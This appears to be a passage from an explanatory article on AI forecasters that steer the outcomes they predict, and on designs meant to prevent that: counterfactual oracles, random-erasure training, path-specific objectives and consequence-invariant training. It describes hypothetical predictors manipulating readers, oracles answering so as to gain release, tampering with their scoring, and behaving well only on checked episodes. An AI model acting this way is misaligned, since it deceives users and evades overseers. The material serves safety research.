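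When a forecaster's answer changes in this test, the change alone isn't evidence of steering. Suppose a researcher asks a model about a café's chances, and says in one version that the landlord will read the forecast and in another that it will stay sealed for a year. An honest predictor may give different answers, because publishing the forecast changes the café's chances. The researcher would have to state how each possible forecast affects the café, then check whether the model's forecast matches the chance that results from it. In another version, the café's chance would be the same whatever the model said. A model that gave a distorted forecast when it had influence and an accurate one when it had none would be behaving like the steering predictor. Even then, it might have made an error because forecasting is harder when the forecast affects the outcome, or it might have copied the way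 human forecasters exaggerate a business's prospects.

porby says that toy experiments could not prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, but that evidence against goal agnosticism would be a major reason to reconsider.

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 on whether language models shift their predictions when told that these affect the outcome. Two recent studies address closely related questions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested the people who receive predictions. Participants made the same choice in five consecutive rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what had resulted. The AI followed a fixed policy that never responded to their choices, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour. Their estimate of its accuracy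 stayed at about 57.6%.

Predictions can therefore change what people do, and become more accurate as a result, even when the predictor cannot be aiming at that effect. This system would also fail the behavioural test for intention, because its predictions would have been the same if the researchers had fixed everyone's choices in advance.

The other study, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), asked five models to propose research ideas and to forecast how well ideas would work. To check whether models favoured their own proposals, the researchers compared each model's forecasts with the other four models' forecasts for the same ideas, adjusting for each model's general optimism. They found no evidence of favouritism. However, the forecasts did not influence the experiments, so this was a test of bias towards a model's own work, not of steering.

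## Designs that keep outcomes out of the training signal

In offline training, a model's answers cannot change the outcomes used to score them, because the text already exists. A forecaster of current events can change those outcomes, since people may act on its forecasts before the events occur. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2019 that different training methods can produce different influence diagrams, so designers may be able to remove an incentive by changing the method. Under several proposals, designers optimise a system in a setting where its answers cannot affect its score through the world, then deploy it where people act on its answers.

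### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's release from confinement, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would therefore give that answer. If its operators always switched it off before anyone read its answers, it would have no incentive to manipulate people, but also no incentive to answer well.

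Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it has answered, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and its users read the answer afterwards. With some small probability there is an "erasure" instead. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the actual outcome and scores the answer against it. If $E$ is 1 when there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, the utility is

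$$U = E \cdot S(Q, Y),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is therefore $P(Y \mid E = 1)$, the probability of the outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the café from the earlier example has a 70% chance of surviving if nobody publishes a forecast. The best forecast is then 0.7, with an expected log score of −0.611 on erased occasions. The forecast of 0.963, which scored best when everyone read it, now scores −1.015. Once users read the forecast of 0.7, the café's chance of surviving becomes 66%.

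The model has no control incentive on the outcome under this design, but an ordinary influence diagram misleadingly admits one. The diagram needs an arrow from the answer to the outcome for the usual case and an arrow from the outcome to the score for erasures, so it contains the path $Q \to Y \to U$. However, the two arrows are never active on the same occasion. After an erasure, a different answer would not change the outcome, and without an erasure, the score is zero whatever the outcome. So $U_{Y_{q'}} = U$ for every alternative answer $q'$, which rules out a control incentive.

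*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) solves this by drawing a twin network, which contains two copies of the world:

$$Q \to Y^{\text{read}}, \qquad Q \to U, \qquad Y^{\text{unread}} \to U.$$

The answer affects the actual outcome, but only the outcome in the world where nobody reads it affects the score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased, the company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If investors and consumers saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned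 to predict what profits would be if no one saw the forecasts. The experiment did not include a network trained on published forecasts for comparison, so it does not show how much manipulation the design prevents.

A forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published can be just what people need when they want a warning. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the earlier traffic example, publishing a probability $p$ made the chance of a jam $1-p$. If the chance of a jam without a forecast is 0.8, the counterfactual oracle announces 0.8, drivers go elsewhere, and the chance falls to 0.2.

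The design requires many questions because the oracle learns only from erasures. At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and users never see those 1,000 answers. An automated system must also be able to score the answers, which rules out vague questions. If users ask whether a medical treatment will work, they get useful answers only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

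Users must also not put an erased question to a second oracle. If they do, the first oracle's best answer becomes a prediction of what happens when people read the second one's answer. With independent erasures at a rate of 1%, people would read the second answer in 99% of the cases that score the first. If both oracles run on the same weights, this reopens a path:

$$\theta \to \text{second answer} \to \text{readers} \to Y \to \text{first score}.$$

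Using one random draw for both oracles would close it, but companies with competing oracles would have to agree to do so.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which is still scored on the outcome but has to choose its answers from a list that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The graph still admits a control incentive on the outcome, but the oracle has few ways to act on it. This protection weakens when answers are combined. Two oracles that supply five bits each can jointly specify any of 1,024 messages, and some of these may be dangerous even if every five-bit half is safe.

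### Training on randomly chosen episodes

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in machine learning terms. An erasure means that the current question becomes a training example. The oracle keeps learning from randomly selected questions by comparing its answers with labels that it had no influence on. People may look at the question to produce the label, but they must not see the oracle's answer. A comment on *problems with counterfactual oracles* similarly separates training episodes, in which nobody who could be manipulated sees the answer, from use episodes, in which people read the answer and the oracle does not learn.

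The random choice matters because a system that cannot predict which data will be used for training cannot behave one way in training and another in use. Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where he proposes labelling a random part of a system's live data, chosen only after the system has given its answers. Because the training examples then come from deployment, this helps with the least secure step in the argument for goal agnosticism, the inference from behaviour in training to behaviour in deployment.

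Random erasures can also separate honest predictors from steering ones, which offline training cannot. A predictor that announces 0.963 for the café, on the assumption that people will read the forecast, loses on average about 0.40 nats per erasure relative to one that announces 0.7. If we again treat training as Bayesian updating, 100 erased forecasts about similar cafés would multiply the odds on the first predictor against the second by roughly $e^{-40}$. Training also disfavours the predictor that announces the fixed point of 0.5, but by only 0.08 nats per erasure.

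This evidence is about frequent behaviour, so a predictor that steered on a single important occasion would have a 99% chance of avoiding an erasure. The draw also has to be unpredictable, because a predictor that could recognise erasures in advance could answer accurately in those cases and steer in the rest.

Published answers may also affect later questions. If today's forecast changes the neighbourhood, it can change the label for tomorrow's erased forecast:

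$$Q_t \to \text{neighbourhood} \to Y_{t+1} \to U_{t+1}.$$

Ordinary updates do not exploit this path, but a selection procedure might. A commenter on Dai's post described an algorithm that keeps a model's weights after every success and randomises them after every failure. A model's weights survive only while it keeps succeeding, so the algorithm favours models whose answers make later episodes easier. The commenter first thought the same was true of gradient descent, but withdrew that claim after Dai and others objected.

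Dai disputed Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs are safe. The oracle might perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while adjusting to a change in the world. It might start giving answers that suit a hostile group because it predicts that the group will take over the scoring system. If it can only approximate human behaviour, its approximation might act like a person with different values.

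Dai also changed his mind about the scoring system. He had argued that an oracle could not tamper with its score if a secure program only measured the distance between answer and label. Alex Turner objected that the program is a physical system, which the oracle might be able to influence. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimise for such tampering, so what mattered was the objective the trained model would end up with.

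Dai first concluded that designers want a model that minimises the true distance between answer and label, not the number the program computes. He then noticed that such a model might still reduce the true distance by changing the label, so designers instead need a model that predicts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would reliably produce one.

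### Cutting a path inside the objective

Erasures require real occasions on which nobody reads the answer. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) replace these occasions with a calculation. They start from parts of the world they call delicate. A variable, such as a person's political opinions, is delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Designers might struggle to write a reward for the right opinions, or think it unethical to try, so a better reward is not the obvious remedy.

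Their method divides the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and the rest, $S$. It scores each action $a$ as if the delicate part had developed in the way it would have after a default action $\bar a$:

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}.$$

In effect, the system optimises in a graph without the arrows from its action and the rest of the state to the delicate part, $Z$. That graph has no path from the action to $Z$, so it admits no control incentive on $Z$, although the arrows still exist in the real world.

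What the recommender shows can depend heavily on the default. Suppose the default is to show apolitical posts, which leave the user calm. A calm user gives apolitical posts 5 clicks and political posts 4, so the system shows apolitical posts. If the default is political posts, clicks are calculated for an agitated user, who gives political posts 6 clicks and apolitical posts 4. The system then shows political posts and agitates the user. It has no control incentive on the user's opinion in either case.

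In the café example, this objective gives the same answer as one of the other methods, and the default determines which one. Let the delicate variable be the way people react to the forecast. If the default is to publish nothing, the best announcement is 0.7, as for the counterfactual oracle. If the default is to announce 0.9, the best announcement is 0.82, which is what one round of retraining would give.

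Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this aim from keeping $Z$ constant. The system may still change $Z$ greatly as a side effect, so the method also requires $Z$ to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but delicate variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives careless handling. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves amid many influences. One bad side effect would show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. They also cite an argument by Armstrong and Gorman that a system might systematically influence a variable correlated with its utility, even with no incentive to do so.

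The calculation can be difficult. Suppose posts affect how long a user stays on the site, and the length of the visit affects both clicks and later opinions. To score political posts, designers need to know how many times the user would click if the visit lasted as long as it would with political posts, but the user's opinions developed as they would with apolitical posts. No experiment can test this, because the visit would need one length for its effect on clicks and another for its effect on opinions. Except for effects over a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine these scores, so designers need a causal model and have to trust its assumptions.

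Holtman's design also avoids real erasures. The system learns about the world in which people read its answers, but chooses each answer in a separate planning world, where erasures occur. For the café, the planning world has no arrow from the answer to its readers, so the best answer is again 0.7. Every user gets an answer, but the system has to predict correctly what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose its records show how cafés fared after published forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9. One model might put the chance of survival without a forecast at 0.7 and another at 0.3. Both could fit those records perfectly, and real erasures would show which was right.

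### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues apply the principle to every stage of training. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has three parts. The first converts source texts into statements that distinguish observed facts from claims that somebody made. The second, the predictor, estimates the probability of any statement. The third, a separate program called the scaffold, queries the predictor and selects what to release. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset of $n$ records.

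Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers after deployment. Their rule covers the objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints, and it applies to predicted and desired effects as well as actual ones. It forbids reinforcement learning from users' reactions or from success in the world, and it forbids choosing between checkpoints by their error after deployment. This seems to exclude even the pooled comparison of café forecasts, which removed the advantage of influencing one's own cafés. Developers may still compare checkpoints on the fixed data, but they give up some of the most relevant evidence about which checkpoint is accurate.

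The predictor can still learn about consequences under this rule. Suppose releasing a forecast has a 30% chance of causing a bank run. The rule allows training to penalise the predictor for estimating 5%, because that estimate departs from the posterior, but not because a bank run would be bad.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically, as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that treats the rearranged futures as $Q$ treats the originals. Training must be as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$, for every possible next version $Q'$ of the predictor. Swapping equally likely futures must therefore make no difference to how training proceeds.

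An example of this symmetry is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. In essence, the chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor could drive the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of going up whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and checking its accuracy would reveal no errors.

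In this example, futures that mirror each other around zero are equally likely under the prior. A predictor that respects the symmetry and forecasts a 75% chance of going up at 5 must forecast 25% at −5. The predictor that drives the number towards 10 forecasts 75% at both, so it breaks the symmetry. A predictor that drives the number towards zero does not break it, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the prior contains. Bengio and colleagues accept that the property is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour. They require it only of the training process, not of a partly trained predictor.

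### Forecasts as interventions

The predictor still has to deal with forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Bengio and colleagues train it to treat a released forecast as an intervention. It can then answer questions such as how likely the café is to survive if the system announces 0.9. The answer is 0.82, and it plays no part in rewarding or penalising the predictor for the café's fate. The scaffold looks for an announcement $q$ that satisfies

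$$q = Q(Y \mid C, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q = q)),$$

where $\widetilde Q$ is the forecast that the system releases. For the café, this gives 0.5.

The bank-run example has three solutions, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the scaffold has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people have audited, and allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no solution exists, the scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest. For example, if a café has an 80% chance of surviving after any forecast below 0.5 and a 20% chance otherwise, no forecast is correct. The scaffold might release 0.5, which is wrong by 30 percentage points.

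A scaffold that announces 0.1 because this makes a bank run less likely is choosing an answer for its effect on the world. If the scaffold's choice is the decision and low expected harm is the utility, the diagram admits a control incentive on the bank run. Bengio and colleagues intend this, because they want any such choice to be made in a program that people can inspect, rather than in the predictor's weights. People can audit the criterion, but the scaffold applies it using the predictor's estimates of harm, so errors in those estimates can lead to a bad choice.

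The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing a forecast, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the forecast if the increase reaches a threshold. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor that underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its whole guarded deployment would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. They then bound the probability that training has produced such a predictor at any step $t$:

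$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define the two factors, they sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before any training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in $10^{12}$ is dangerous in every band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by no more than 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in $10^9$. If training could multiply it by $10^{12}$, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

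The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound. The hard part is showing that the two factors are small.

The argument for $R_{\text{shell}}$ is again one from rarity, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where the harm requires wrong safety judgements on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of $10^{-20000}$ would make all 10,000. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. If an internal optimiser caused all the errors and took only 20 more bits to specify than an honest predictor, the earlier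 simplicity-based estimate would put the fraction near one in a million.

The fraction of predictors that are dangerous would be hard to measure directly, because random weights almost never give accurate predictions. Sampling them would therefore reveal almost nothing about the low-loss bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could refute a claim that they are rare by finding many, but it could not confirm the claim.

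For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the argument is that consequence-invariant training can favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. One test, proposed in an appendix, is whether information available during training, such as gradients, can identify predictors in a stand-in for the dangerous group. If it can, training might also be able to concentrate on dangerous predictors. The appendix also contains a sharper bound, in which dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows, but this advantage can disappear if dangerous errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss.

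| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from the definitions of the two factors | Proved, given a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ |
| The Bayesian posterior satisfies the symmetry | Proved |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite | Assumed |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small enough to be useful | Argued informally, with no estimate for a real system |
| A guarded system that used the exact posterior would be safe enough | Assumed |
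| Training approaches the posterior, and questions keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal support |

The bound holds for any training process with a known $C_{\text{bad}}$, including reinforcement learning, so it does not formally require consequence-invariant training. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, but the paper does not derive a value from it. For readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. If training eventually reaches the posterior, and a guarded system using the posterior is safe, then the final system is safe too. This result does not cover a predictor released before training converges.

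Both results rely on the posterior's estimates of danger. If the dataset contains too little information to reveal a hazard, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still cause harm.

### Later datasets and excluded risks

Consequence-invariance applies to one training run at a time. If people later observe what the predictor's answers caused, they may add those observations to the dataset for another run. This creates the path

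$$\theta_k \to \text{released answers} \to \text{outcomes} \to \text{dataset}_{k+1} \to U_{k+1}.$$

New data on which forecasts the system released, and what followed, can improve the predictor by helping it learn how people respond to forecasts. The causal path through this data creates an incentive only if developers use later results to decide which line of predictors to continue. The same is true when text by earlier models appears in later training corpora.

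Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future predictors. Read strictly, this would conflict with a sensible precaution, because a developer that withdraws a predictor after it has done harm and trains a replacement has selected on consequences. But a few such choices add only limited pressure. If each independent run has a probability $p$ of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is at most $10p$. Choosing one of the ten, for whatever reason, therefore multiplies the risk by no more than ten. Repeated rounds are more worrying, because ten rounds of choosing among ten variants of the previous winner could in principle multiply the risk by up to $10^{10}$.

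The safety argument covers only misaligned goals within the predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, attackers who manipulate its inputs, or harm from honest mistakes, which could come from too little data or computing power. The guardrail also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency.

Agentic programs built on the predictor need their own safety argument. Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that a useful AI system must run experiments, search for information and use tools. They reply that the scaffold can do these things without changing the predictor. For any learned component that chooses tools, a call should count as successful if it improves the prediction, not if it brings about some result in the world. Training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would restore the selection pressure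 the design is meant to remove.

They also leave open what happens when several predictors interact. Predictors that are safe separately might be unsafe together, because one predictor's released forecast could become part of another's evidence, much as a second oracle's answer can affect the outcome that scores the first.

The proposal would be hard to adopt. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting texts into marked statements but give no finished method. The predictor also cannot start from an existing language model, though they think experiments with one could provide useful evidence. Their argument therefore does not apply to current language models, even before those models undergo reinforcement learning.

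### Comparing the designs

Different designs can estimate different quantities. For the café, the counterfactual oracle gives 0.7, the chance of survival if nobody reads a forecast, while Scientist AI would give 0.5, the forecast that remains correct after people read it. Which number a user needs depends on whether they want to know what would happen without the forecast or what will happen with it.

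| Design | Path cut | Cost | Path that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | From answer to outcome, whenever the answer earns a score | Few scored answers, and users go without those | Published answers affect people and perhaps later labels |
| Counterfactual planning | From answer to readers, in the planning world | The system must predict a situation it may never have observed | People read and respond to every answer |
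| Path-specific objective | From action to the delicate variable, in the calculation of the score | Designers need a suitable default and a reliable causal model | Actions can still change the delicate variable as a side effect |
| Consequence-invariant training | From the effects of deployment to the training score and the choice of checkpoint | Developers cannot train or select on live results, and must build a new kind of dataset and predictor | The scaffold chooses answers by their predicted effects, and observed effects can enter later datasets |
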